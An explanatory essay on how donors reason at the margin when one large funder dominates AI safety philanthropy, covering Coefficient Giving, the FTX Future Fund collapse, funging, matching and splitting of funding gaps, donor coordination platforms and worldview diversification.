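# Large donors, donor coordination and the limits of marginal reasoning

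## Marginal reasoning and the large funders of AI safety

Marginal reasoning in philanthropy means choosing where to give by asking how much good one more dollar would do, given what others have spent or will spend anyway. It is the usual method of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out where their money and careers do the most good. An effective altruist with $1,000 to give asks what would happen because of her donation that would not happen without it, rather than which charity is the most admirable or which problem is the largest.

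Marginal reasoning suits a donor who is one among very many. It works less well in a field such as AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, because one funder supplies more than half of the philanthropic money and its decisions change how much good everyone else's next dollar does. Some donors adjust their marginal estimates for how other donors react. Others ask how to divide a very large budget between rival moral outlooks, or what donors should do together.

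### What one more dollar does

The marginal value of a dollar is the good it does given what donors have already spent. In a hypothetical training programme for AI safety researchers, the first $100,000 trains 20 people who go on to work in the field, the second trains 12, the third 6 and the fourth 2. Once the programme has $200,000, the next $100,000 will train 6 more researchers. A donor who went by the average so far, 16 per $100,000, would expect well over twice as many researchers as her money will train.

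The falling numbers are a case of diminishing returns: each further dollar does less good than the one before, usually because an organisation does its best things first. (Some projects have lumpy returns instead, and do little until their money reaches a threshold.)

A funding bar is the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will make a grant. A funder with a bar of 5 researchers per $100,000 pays for the first three steps of the programme and refuses the fourth. A programme's funding gap, which effective altruists also call its room for more funding, is the additional money it could use well. If the programme already has $200,000, its gap at this bar is $100,000. The gap depends on the bar, so if the funder raises its bar to 8, the gap falls to zero even though the programme hasn't changed.

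Let V(x) be the good a project does with x dollars. A gift of g dollars adds V(x + g) − V(x), which for small g is close to g × V′(x), where V′(x) is the marginal value at x. Using this approximation requires two assumptions.

The first condition is that the gift is too small to move the project along its returns curve. The shortcut works for a gift of $1,000 to a programme that already has $200,000, which buys about 0.06 of a researcher. A donor of $200,000 who used the same rate would expect 12 researchers but get 8, because the second half of her gift falls on the fourth step, where each dollar buys less.

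The second assumption is that other donors do not react to her gift, so x stays the same whether or not she gives. Suppose a large funder had meant to fill the whole gap and now gives $1,000 less because she gave $1,000. The programme ends up with the same amount as it would have had without her gift, and her money has in effect gone to whatever the large funder spends its saved $1,000 on. Effective altruists call this funging. A small gift meets the first assumption almost automatically, but its size does not make the second any more likely to hold.

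### Who pays for AI safety

Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, started the foundation Good Ventures in 2011. It has no staff of its own. Tuna recalls in the Stanford PACS interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that there was then almost no infrastructure for people who had a great deal of money and no fixed idea of where to give it. So the couple worked with GiveWell, a charity evaluator founded by Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld in 2007, to build a separate project to research causes and recommend grants. The project, first called GiveWell Labs and later Open Philanthropy, made its first AI safety grants in 2015, when the field was very small. It was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025 to reflect its shift from serving one couple to serving many donors. That year it directed over $200 million, across all its causes, from people other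 than Tuna and Moskovitz.

Effective altruist money had long come mostly from a few donors. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers, estimated in 2021 that donors had committed about $46 billion to the movement's causes. Good Ventures and the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, held about $39 billion of it. The movement was then giving away roughly $420 million a year, about 60% of it through Open Philanthropy. These estimates were rough, but the money would still have been concentrated among a few donors under any plausible correction.

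AI safety funding is at least as concentrated. The table gives estimates in millions of dollars, based on public information, and many are only informed guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
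| Smaller funders together | about 25 | about 55 |
| Total | about 550 | about 1,800 |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 73% | 56% |

According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its grantmaking staff expect about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures in 2026 and further money from dozens of other funders. Most of the $1 billion therefore comes from the couple behind Good Ventures, but Coefficient also influences how other funders' money is spent.

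Coefficient's 2025 share of the money these funders move is probably higher than 73%. Some dollars are counted twice because Coefficient gives to smaller grantmakers on the list, and removing the duplicates would shrink the total but not Coefficient's $400 million. That figure also includes only public grants. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) thought that Open Philanthropy's public database might then have been missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks, which include AI. However, the list leaves out governments, private individuals and the AI companies' own safety teams, so 73% is a share of organised philanthropy, not of all spending on AI safety.

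The 2026 column contains projections, and the newer funders' figures are the least certain. Longview advises wealthy donors and moves most of its money through recommendations to them. The total reported on its website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, and the $350 million projection comes from doubling that half-year's growth. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in the company OpenAI, had announced $130 million in grants and a plan to give $1 billion across all its causes. The $250 million figure is a guess at how much of its giving will go to AI safety. If both funders' figures turned out to be half of what is projected, Coefficient's share would be about two-thirds.

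Still, if the projections hold, the money outside Coefficient is growing faster than the money inside it, from about $150 million to nearly $800 million in a year. More money may follow. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient as a favourite of executives at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and reports that Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation will probably be the two main vehicles for donations from Silicon Valley's new AI fortunes. That would bring in new donors but few new decision-makers. The table has no line for holders of Anthropic shares, and some of their donations may already be counted in the lines for Coefficient or Longview.

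Small donors, meanwhile, are losing one of the older funds they could give through. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* announces that the Long-Term Future Fund is closing. Since 2017, the fund had pooled donations to make small grants to individuals and new projects. Its managers will distribute most of the remaining balance, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new shared grant round, and the rest will seed another AI safety fund.

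Such dependence means that one household's preferences affect the whole field. In June 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding a handful of sub-causes and, by default, to enter no new ones in the near term. The sub-causes made up less than 5% of its annual grants, and Open Philanthropy apologised to the grantees for the unwelcome surprise. Although the change was small for Good Ventures, a project with no other large supporter could have lost most of its budget, and a donor who had passed over that project because it seemed well funded would have had to reconsider.

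### The FTX Future Fund

A second very large funder appeared in February 2022 and disappeared that November. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, had gone into finance with the stated aim of giving away his earnings. In February the FTX Foundation, which he and several colleagues funded, opened a Future Fund for projects to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Effective altruists call such giving longtermist, and much of it goes to work on AI and on preventing catastrophic pandemics. The FTX Future Fund (2022) planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and believed it could in principle deploy up to $1 billion, more than twice what the whole movement had been giving annually. It especially wanted projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

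The FTX Future Fund spent quickly. By June 2022 it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to its first update (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Its staff chose $73 million of these. An open call drew over 1,700 applications, and the Fund accepted 69 of them, for about $26 million. Another $31 million came from "regrantors", more than a hundred outsiders who each had a budget from the Fund. AI received 76 of the grants but only $20 million, about 15% of the money, so the Fund mattered to AI safety mainly as part of a larger pool of longtermist funding that AI projects also drew on.

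Accounts of the final total differ. Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, reports that the Fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September. Beaty and Gamboa (2022), in *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried’s ‘effective altruism’ mindset for FTX troubles*, attribute $190 million to the FTX Foundation and related nonprofits together, while Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* credits all $190 million to the Fund. Beaty and Gamboa's attribution is more specific, and if it is right, $160 million is the Fund's total and $190 million is the wider group's.

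Neither sum measures what grantees had received. In October, the Foundation claimed in a New York Times story carried by Khaleej Times that it had given away $140 million, $90 million of it through the Fund, but it was unclear how much of this had reached recipients. The Fund had pledged $7.5 million to Our World in Data, a research publisher, but the publisher had refused the grant after its trustees looked into the donor.

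FTX's share of longtermist giving is harder to establish, but two-fifths, perhaps somewhat more, is a reasonable guess. Inside Philanthropy reported, without naming a source, that the Fund was expected to make as much as 40% of the year's longtermist grants. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* (2022), a tally of public grants from August 2022, split the $139.5 million of longtermist grants then on record into $97 million from FTX and $42.5 million from Open Philanthropy. That would put FTX's share at about 70%, but Open Philanthropy published its grants with a long delay, so the true share was probably lower. A commenter on *FTX FAQ* used the same tally to project a share of 35%, but of all effective altruist giving, including global health.

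In November customers rushed to withdraw billions of dollars from FTX, and on the 11th the company filed for bankruptcy. The Fund's team had resigned the night before, warning that many committed grants would probably go unpaid. There was no endowment to pay them from because, as Bankman-Fried had explained in October, he was not liquid enough to set one up and gave as he went along. 80,000 Hours had cautioned a year earlier that the value of FTX could easily fall by 80% in a crash, so that risk was known, though prosecutors and customers had yet to uncover the fraud.

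In October 2022, a donor reasoning at the margin would have taken the Fund's grants as given, as part of the x in V(x). By mid-November, x had dropped for many projects at once. Work that had been comfortably funded now had a funding gap, and the value of the next dollar rose even for donors who had never dealt with FTX.

### The pause and the higher bar

On 10 November Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, announced that it was pausing most new longtermist commitments while it worked out where to set its bar for funding. If FTX's grantees lost their funder, Open Philanthropy would have many more opportunities to choose among, so it would have to fund a smaller fraction of them. Karnofsky also thought the bar should rise because Open Philanthropy's available capital had fallen over the year, partly because Meta's share price had dropped, and because the longtermist community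 had been growing along with Open Philanthropy's rate of spending. The pause exempted urgent grants that looked very likely to clear any new bar, and Open Philanthropy continued to honour its existing commitments.

It also invited applications from stranded FTX grantees who worked on AI risk, biosecurity or the growth of the longtermist community. People who had received their money but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors could apply too. Open Philanthropy would judge these applicants by the standard it applied to everyone else, with some allowance for the value of stability after a sudden shock. It did not promise to take over the Fund's portfolio, and it warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of applicants. Other donors could get in touch if there was a serious chance that they would contribute more than $250,000.

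Readers of Karnofsky's announcement disagreed about how far the funding bar should move. One pointed out that the crash had shrunk the money available but not the supply of talent, ideas and vetted projects, so marginal returns to funding should now be unusually high and a funder with reserves should spend more in the next year. Another replied that FTX's approval did not prove that a project was good, and that some of the projects it funded should perhaps close after a short exit grant. A third argument was that a funder that expects its bar to fall later, say because new billionaires are likely to arrive, should lower it now, since otherwise it rejects grants today that are better than those it will make later. On this argument the bar should jump only when resources change unexpectedly, but FTX's collapse was unexpected, so even this argument supported some rise.

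In January 2023 Karnofsky published the result. Open Philanthropy had ranked nearly all its longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX-associated funders, by asking, for any two grants, which it would make if it could make only one. It sometimes ranked parts of a grant separately, because the first $1 million to a project might do far more than the next. It then divided the list into tiers and compared the cost of funding everything down to each tier with what it could afford to spend in a year. Under the new guidance, it would fund everything in tier 4 or better, plus tier 5 grants that met certain conditions, such as taking little time to investigate.

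About 40% of Open Philanthropy's past longtermist grantmaking, by dollars, fell in tier 4 or better, and about 70% in tier 5 or better. Karnofsky's point estimate was that 55% would have met the new bar. He thought the other 45% fell short because the alternatives had improved, not because the grants had been bad. He expected total longtermist spending to stay flat or rise, because so many good projects now lacked a funder.

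These figures cannot isolate the effect of losing FTX. The fall in Open Philanthropy's capital and the growth of the field also raised the bar in the same months, and Karnofsky did not say how much each contributed. One shock of more than $100 million also doesn't show how a large funder responds when a private donor gives a project $5,000. But the episode does show that the second assumption can fail on a large scale. The loss of FTX changed which projects Open Philanthropy would fund, and Open Philanthropy publicly explained how at the time.

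Karnofsky also described two ways of setting a funding bar. Ideally, he thought, a funder would set it by value. The funder would estimate the good per dollar of every grant, including future grants it doesn't yet know about, using the reduction in the chance of an existential catastrophe as a rough proxy. It would then make any grant that beat the worst one it would otherwise ever make. Open Philanthropy instead set its bar by budget. It chose a rate of spending that, if roughly doubled, would exhaust the available capital within about 20 years, and funded grants in ranked order until that budget ran out. Karnofsky had seen several attempts to set the bar by value and had made some himself, but none had produced advice he trusted enough to follow over his informal judgement.

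A budget-based bar makes it harder for other donors to reason at the margin. A small donor may want to compare Open Philanthropy's last grant with her own best option, but the bar does not measure how good that grant is, even for the funder. The bar also depended on familiarity with particular grants, since "tier 4" meant as good as certain examples the staff knew. Several readers asked for the full list, and a few grantees offered to have their own tiers made public. Others doubted that outsiders would interpret a hasty ranking correctly.

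In global health, where results are easier to measure, funders do state their bars as multiples of a benchmark. These bars also change with the amount of money available. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* reports that in 2026, the year of that gift, GiveWell lowered its bar from 8 times its benchmark to 6, and Coefficient Giving halved its own from 2,000 times to 1,000. A project that fell a third short of Coefficient Giving's bar in 2025 would have cleared it comfortably a year later without improving.

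## How a large donor's response changes what a small gift does

A small donor can keep reasoning at the margin when other donors react to her, as long as her estimate includes their reactions. She needs to know how much less (or more) the large funder will give to a project because of her gift, and what the funder will do with that money instead. The calculation is simple once she knows both, but finding them out is harder, partly because a large funder can choose its response with small donors' behaviour in mind.

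### The giver's dilemma

GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob will fill it, she does best to support something else instead. Bob has the same incentive, so both have a reason to hide their plans and wait. GiveWell thought that ideally they would be honest with each other and each pay half. It faced this problem repeatedly in 2014, when it was advising both Good Ventures and the general public on which charities to support.

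Michelle Hutchinson, who commented on the post, thought a more cooperative pair could do even better. If Alice and Bob have similar values, neither needs to care who fills the gap. One of them could fill it alone, and they could look together for the best use of the other's money. This is close to team reasoning, in which each person does her part in the best joint plan. Paying half each suits donors who trust their own judgement more than each other's.

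The real case that year involved the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. A donor told GiveWell privately that he planned to give SCI $1 million. GiveWell thought SCI could use $6.3 million before further funding became much less effective, while the donor would have set the limit at $8.3 million. If GiveWell had counted his gift towards its own maximum, it would have directed little or no further money to SCI, which would have ended up with about $6.3 million. If he had kept quiet and given only after other donors had reached that maximum, SCI would have had $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target at $6.8 million, halfway between the two. His $1 million therefore added about $500,000 to SCI's income, and the other half in effect went to charities that GiveWell preferred at that point.

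Later that month GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma” – part II* (2014) offered similar terms to anyone who disagreed with one of its maximums. GiveWell would raise the maximum by half of the donor's gift when it allocated money others had given it to distribute. It did not want to cancel out gifts that reflected a different view of which charity was best, but it was much more willing to cancel out gifts to a charity that had run out of productive uses for money.

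The half was a convention, and David Barry, another commenter, worked out alternatives that weighted each side's target in proportion to its money. Under his preferred one, the SCI donor's $1 million would have raised the charity's income by only about $220,000.

### The value of a gift after offsetting

Budolfson and Spears, a philosopher and an economist, describe the good done by a donated dollar as a product of three factors:

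- the change in good done for each change in the charity's activity
- the change in activity for each change in the charity's budget
- the change in budget for each dollar donated

A charity can top a ranking based on the first two factors even if the last factor is zero, which happens when another donor reduces their own giving to the charity by the full amount of the gift. Budolfson and Spears call this a hidden zero, because the factors are multiplied and a single zero makes the product zero.

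The product covers only the good done through that charity, however, and the other donor still has the money it saved. Suppose a large donor offsets a share f of a small gift, so that the charity's budget rises by only 1 − f for each dollar. If a dollar is worth c at the charity and n in the large donor's next-best use, the gift is worth, per dollar:

(1 − f) × c + f × n

Suppose c is 10, n is 6 and f is 0.8. The gift is then worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8 per dollar. A project worth 7.5 per dollar that the large donor will not fund is therefore the better choice, although it looks a quarter worse than one worth 10. The ranking changes when f passes 0.625, so the small donor only needs to judge whether f is above or below that figure.

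Even when f is 1, the gift in this example is worth 6. It would be worth nothing only if the large donor left the saved money unspent or spent it on something the small donor considers worthless, and it would do harm only if the large donor spent it on something the small donor considers harmful.

When c and n are equal, f drops out of the formula. A large donor makes them equal, by its own estimates, if it spreads its money so that the last dollar does equal good everywhere. In late 2025 Coefficient Giving chose a range for its 2026 allocation to GiveWell that it thought would roughly equalise the two organisations' bars. A funder that follows this rule will offset other people's gifts to GiveWell, since those gifts lower GiveWell's bar by letting it fund weaker opportunities. A donor who agrees with Coefficient's estimates loses little from the offset, but she loses more if she disagrees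 with Coefficient about what is valuable.

She may also disagree about when to spend. If the large donor returns the saved dollar to its reserves, n is the value of a dollar spent later, perhaps many years later. In AI safety, a dollar could achieve less after such a delay. Coefficient Giving itself holds that money received today is worth more to an organisation than money arriving in two years, because it takes time to hire and plan.

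### Funging, matching and splitting

By 2015 Good Ventures could have given GiveWell's top charities anything from nothing to more than $100 million. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compares three ways of choosing the amount. GiveWell wanted to fill the best funding gaps, but it also expected individuals to give tens of millions of dollars that year and did not want to drive those donors away.

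Under funging, Good Ventures would wait until individuals had done their December giving and then fill the remaining gaps. The charities would get everything they could use well, at the lowest immediate cost to Good Ventures. But Good Ventures would give less by the full amount of every individual's gift. GiveWell thought most individuals would not notice this unprompted, and it did not want its recommendations to appeal only to people who misunderstood them. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali* (2016), Ali, an economist, predicted that donors might take a couple of years to realise that their gifts made no difference. He noted that people in contribution experiments also take time to respond to changed incentives.

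Under matching, Good Ventures would give a dollar for every dollar that individuals gave. This would strengthen individuals' incentive to give, but it would also let them decide how much Good Ventures gave and to which charities. The results could be far from what GiveWell thought best.

Under splitting, Good Ventures would commit to paying exactly its fair share of a charity's funding gap, however much others gave. An individual's dollar then raises the charity's budget by a dollar. But part of the gap stays open if individuals do not give enough.

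The table applies the formula to each approach, again with c = 10 and n = 6. Matching makes f negative because the large donor gives more, not less.

| Approach | Large donor's response to another $1 | f | Value of the $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funging | Gives $1 less | 1 | 6 |
| Splitting | No change | 0 | 10 |
| Matching | Gives $1 more | −1 | 14 |

A matched dollar is worth 14 and not 20, because the large donor takes its matching dollar from a use worth 6.

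GiveWell chose splitting, except for the most valuable gaps. It wanted Good Ventures to fill all of those, which would take $24.9 million, and half of a wider group of gaps that also suited individual donors, which would take about $44.4 million. It recommended the larger sum. GiveWell picked 50% largely because the figure was clearly not based on a forecast of individual giving. Using such a forecast would have indirectly reintroduced funging.

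The $44.4 million then went to the gaps in order of priority until it ran out, which left individuals with gaps that GiveWell ranked lower but still found fairly attractive. Splitting kept f at zero for individual donors but also reduced c.

Ali had not seen splitting before, but he thought it defensible. Under splitting, the large donor moves first, and everyone else can see how much is left to raise. He and Karnofsky also discussed a mixed approach, in which Good Ventures would pay half of each gap, wait, and then fill half of what remained. Each dollar from an individual would reduce the second grant by 50 cents, so f is 0.5 and the dollar is worth 8.

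GiveWell stopped using the splitting method for its top charities after a year. From 2016, Good Ventures gave to them from a budget it set with Open Philanthropy, and the amount was not tied to the size of the charities' funding gaps. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, recommended $50 million. He still favoured splitting as the default for the hardest coordination problems, but for the top charities he now gave more weight to how much good Open Philanthropy's last dollar would do when it was eventually spent.

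His tentative guess was that the last dollar would do more good than a dollar given to the top charities at the time. He imagined four independent developments, such as a change of view about the moral importance of animals or of the far future, each with a 10% chance of making the last dollar five times as good as a dollar to those charities. The chance that at least one would happen is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The last dollar would then do about 5 × 0.34 = 1.7 times as much good in expectation, even if it were worthless when none of them happened. On these numbers n is greater than c, so offsetting would make a small gift more valuable, at least to someone who shares Open Philanthropy's values. A donor who cares only about people in poverty today could reasonably see offsetting as a loss.

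Good Ventures' share later moved far from half. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announces a one-off increase from $175 million to $1 billion. In *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell expects its grants from all sources to approach or exceed $1 billion that year, so the commitment roughly equals a year of its grantmaking.

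### Fair shares and gaps that carry over

Hoffman, in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, found it strange that Good Ventures, a foundation with about $10 billion to give, did not fully fund the charities its own adviser recommended. He compared this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to defect although both do better if both cooperate. Small donors had not begun to hold back, so he saw no reason for Good Ventures to start. If it did insist on giving only its fair share, he thought its size made 80% or more a likelier share than 50%. He also thought partial funding misled the public, because people would infer that the top charities were among the best uses of Good Ventures' money and that there was not enough money to fund them fully. He doubted that both were true.

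Karnofsky replied that the aim had been to approximate the deal that a friendly conversation with individual donors would have produced, had one been possible. He expected individual giving to grow, but more slowly if Good Ventures always provided all the funding. He also worried that full funding would be hard to withdraw later, and that other donors would learn to leave any cause Good Ventures entered.

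Their disagreement about the share depends on whether a fair share should reflect current giving or wealth. In 2014 Good Ventures expected to give only a bit more than all individual donors combined, so half was about right based on current giving. Hoffman's figure was more plausible based on wealth. Neither figure changes f, though. If Good Ventures had fixed its share at 80%, a small donor's dollar would still have added a full dollar to the charity's budget, as long as a gap remained.

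Karnofsky's case for leaving a larger gap depends on his belief that individuals would otherwise have done less good with their money. But GiveWell could have recommended other charities to them, and whether they would have followed those recommendations is an empirical question that neither man settled.

Hoffman worried more about attention than about money. He knew of several cases in which effective altruists had hesitated to investigate a possible grant because they feared interfering with Open Philanthropy. A donor who never looks at a project cannot discover that the large funder has overlooked it, and the formula does not account for this loss.

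Carl Shulman objected in *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) that splitting keeps f at zero only within a single year. If an unfilled gap carries over, a small gift this year reduces next year's gap, and so the amount the large donor gives then.

Suppose the whole unfilled gap carries over and the large donor pays half of it each year. An extra $1,000 now makes next year's gap $1,000 smaller, so the large donor gives $500 less. The gap left after that grant is still $500 smaller than it would have been, so the large donor gives $250 less the year after, then $125 less, and so on. These reductions add up to $1,000, so the large donor eventually offsets the whole gift. If only half of any unfilled gap carries over, the total offset is about a third. A one-time opportunity, such as a single conference, has no gap to carry over, so this kind of offset doesn't occur.

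GiveWell had noticed the link in 2014 but thought it was loose, because circumstances change a lot from year to year and Good Ventures' grants tended to be round numbers. Rounding, however, need not reduce the average effect of a small gift on the grant. Suppose a funder subtracts a charity's other income from its needs and rounds the grant to the nearest $1 million. A $5,000 gift usually won't change the grant, but it has about a 1 in 200 chance of lowering it by $1 million, so the average offset is still $5,000.

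### Offsetting in AI safety

Nobody seems to have measured how far AI safety funders offset one another. Grant records would not easily show this, because promising organisations tend to attract more money from all funders, which could hide any offsetting. The best evidence is what Coefficient Giving has disclosed about its own choices, which suggests that f varies a great deal between projects.

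Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) claims that Coefficient can typically recommend grants to outside donors that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. If Good Ventures would spend any money it saves on that same marginal funding, then by this estimate a gift to one of the recommended projects does 2 to 5 times as much good as a gift that Good Ventures fully offsets. Coefficient did not publish the calculation, and it was trying to attract donors at the time. The estimate covers opportunities that its staff select for people giving at least $250,000 a year, so a donor choosing alone with $1,000 may not do as well.

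Coefficient gives reasons for the difference. Good Ventures declines some projects that Coefficient's staff consider outstanding, and f is zero for these unless another funder reacts. The source of the money also matters in policy work. A conservative group benefits from recognisably conservative funders, and a European group from European funders, so a dollar from Good Ventures does not fully replace a dollar from another donor.

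Many of Coefficient's top grantees also want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. This can create an implicit match, in which a dollar from another funder allows Good Ventures to give about a dollar more. The size of the match depends on the grantee's limit. A grantee that accepts up to half of its budget from Good Ventures can take an extra dollar for each outside dollar, but one that accepts only up to a third can take an extra 50 cents. The outside dollar brings in extra money only if Good Ventures wants to give more than the limit allows.

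Offsetting is more likely at organisations that Coefficient already funds generously. In 2026 its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical AI safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. A small gift made after such a grant is settled will hardly change that grant, but it may lower the next one if Coefficient looks at the organisation's other income at renewal, much as in Shulman's argument.

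Coefficient also names staff time as the main limit on its growth, and it expects to keep turning down good proposals. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that a project is bad, and a small donor who funds a rejected project displaces little of Coefficient's money. Staff time also affects n, because a dollar that Coefficient saves when someone else gives may not pay for another grant this year if nobody has time to investigate one.

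Good Ventures' withdrawals in 2024 show how quickly f can change. It withdrew from less than 10% of any one focus area, including work on farmed invertebrates, wild animals and the moral status of digital minds. Good Ventures, not Open Philanthropy's staff, made the decision, and explained that its leaders lacked the time and energy to engage with so many strategies. It stressed that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, and hoped that other donors would take over some of that work.

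Good Ventures stopped offsetting other people's gifts to projects in these areas. In the earlier example, this lowers f from 0.8 to 0 and raises the value of a dollar from 6.8 to 10. The value rises further if the project has lost money it was using well. But another funder may step in and begin offsetting gifts. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that had relied on Good Ventures to fund much of this work, secured support from the Navigation Fund for its insect welfare research through 2026. Other invertebrate and wild animal projects still lacked secure funding.

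Good Ventures can also return to areas it has left. On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was again open to work on digital minds and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy projects case by case. Open Philanthropy's appeal for more funders, published the next day, still used some conservative policy groups as its example of a poor fit. A small donor who wants to avoid offsetting therefore needs recent information, because a year-old list of excluded areas could mislead her.

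### Sharing the bill through Lightcone Commons

Donors who can talk to each other have less need to guess what the others will fund. In *Lightcone Commons* (2026), Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, introduces a platform on which funders agree who will pay for what. Each funder controls its own separate budget and submits a list of projects in order of priority, with the amount it would give to each before moving on to the next. Funders can also delegate these choices to evaluators, who submit their own lists.

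When several funders want the same project, they split its cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one has $10 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while another has $5 million and would go up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

The software builds on a process that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes, in which each recommender specifies a marginal value function for every application. An algorithm then allocates money on behalf of each recommender in turn. Recommenders thus give the algorithm explicit estimates of V′(x), which a lone donor has to make in her head.

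Offsetting still happens under this system. If a donor with $100,000 joins and wants the same project as a funder with $10 million, she pays about 1% of the cost and the larger funder pays that much less. But the larger funder then puts what it saved toward the next project in its order, and she can simulate how the participants would split each bill before she commits any money.

Like Alice and Bob, a funder who expects others to pay for a project can still be tempted to leave it out of her order and save her share. The main safeguard is that everyone can respond when a funder changes her budget or order, and the round ends only when all the funders approve their final grants. If they keep responding to each other without agreeing, Habryka can broker a compromise or remove a funder.

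The platform is for people who give away at least $100,000 a year, so most small donors cannot use it directly. In its first round, with recommendations due by 23 October 2026, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing funder of AI safety, offered $10 million if other funders put in $10 million. The other pledges on the tentative list came to a little over $14 million, including about $5 million from Moskovitz. Without his pledge, they would have totalled roughly $9.3 million, just short of the condition, so it could have decided whether Tallinn's $10 million entered the round. Adding another $100,000 to the full list would not have affected Tallinn's contribution, because the other pledges already met his condition.

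## Why a large funder divides its money between worldviews

A donor with $1,000 can choose one cause and leave the rest to other people, but a funder with billions has to decide how much each cause gets. That decision depends on questions that evidence may never settle, such as whether a chicken's suffering matters and how much weight to give people who will live centuries from now. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky defined a worldview as a set of debatable moral, factual and methodological beliefs that favours one kind of giving. Open Philanthropy found several worldviews plausible and put substantial money behind each, a policy it called worldview diversification.

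### The case for backing only the best guess

Karnofsky began with the argument against his own policy. GiveWell estimated at the time that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns for cage-free eggs spared more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen's life is 25% better for two years, the campaigns provide the equivalent of one year of hen life for about a cent.

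Someone who values a hen-year as highly as a human year should therefore think the campaigns are 10,000 times as cost-effective as the malaria charity. If she values a human year 10 to 100 times as highly as a hen-year, the campaigns are still 100 to 1,000 times as cost-effective. If she thinks hens don't matter at all, the campaigns achieve nothing. Only a narrow range of values would make the two causes about equally good, so one of them is probably far better than the other.

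A funder that wants to do the most good in expectation could put all its money behind the worldview with the highest expected value, even if that worldview is probably wrong. If a worldview has a 1% chance of being right, and its grants would do 10,000 times as much good as the alternatives if it is, those grants are worth 100 times as much in expectation. Investors diversify partly to avoid ruin, but Karnofsky saw no equivalent of bankruptcy for a philanthropist whose grants fail. Open Philanthropy aimed to be risk-neutral, so he needed other reasons to diversify.

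### Ten worldviews and one budget

His first reason was diminishing returns. For causes such as farm animal welfare and AI risk, he guessed that, beyond a certain point, ten times the money would do only about twice the good. He then imagined a funder choosing among ten worldviews, one of which was five times as good as each of the other nine.

Suppose the funder has ten units of money to divide among ten worldviews. One unit does 5 units of good in the best worldview and 1 in each of the other nine. Suppose also that returns diminish, so that ten units spent on one worldview do only twice as much good as one unit. Giving all ten units to the best worldview then does 2 × 5 = 10 units of good, while giving one unit to each worldview does 5 + 9 = 14.

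An equal split is not the best division, however. Suppose, for illustration, that good grows as money to the power 0.30, so that ten times the money does about twice the good, which fits Karnofsky's guess. The funder then does the most good when the last dollar it gives to each worldview achieves the same amount.

| Division of ten units of money | Best worldview gets | Each other worldview gets | Good done |
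|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to the best | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Equal split | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Best division on this curve | 5.3 (53%) | 0.53 (5%) | 15.7 |

This is marginal reasoning applied to a whole budget. The funder still sends each dollar where it will do the most good, but it has so much money that the best place changes as it spends. The curve also assumes that even tiny sums do some good, which would be wrong for a cause with lumpy returns.

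Karnofsky thought that hidden errors strengthened the case for splitting. Suppose one of the ten worldviews, nobody knows which, is really worth 1,000 per unit of money, and another is worth nothing. An equal split is sure to put some money into the valuable one, and does at least 1,008 units of good. Backing only the apparent best has a 10% chance of choosing the valuable one and a 10% chance of choosing the worthless one, so it does 2 × (100 + 4) = 208 units in expectation. But the split's advantage still comes from diminishing returns. If ten times the money did ten times the good, backing the apparent best would do 1,040 units in expectation, slightly more than the split.

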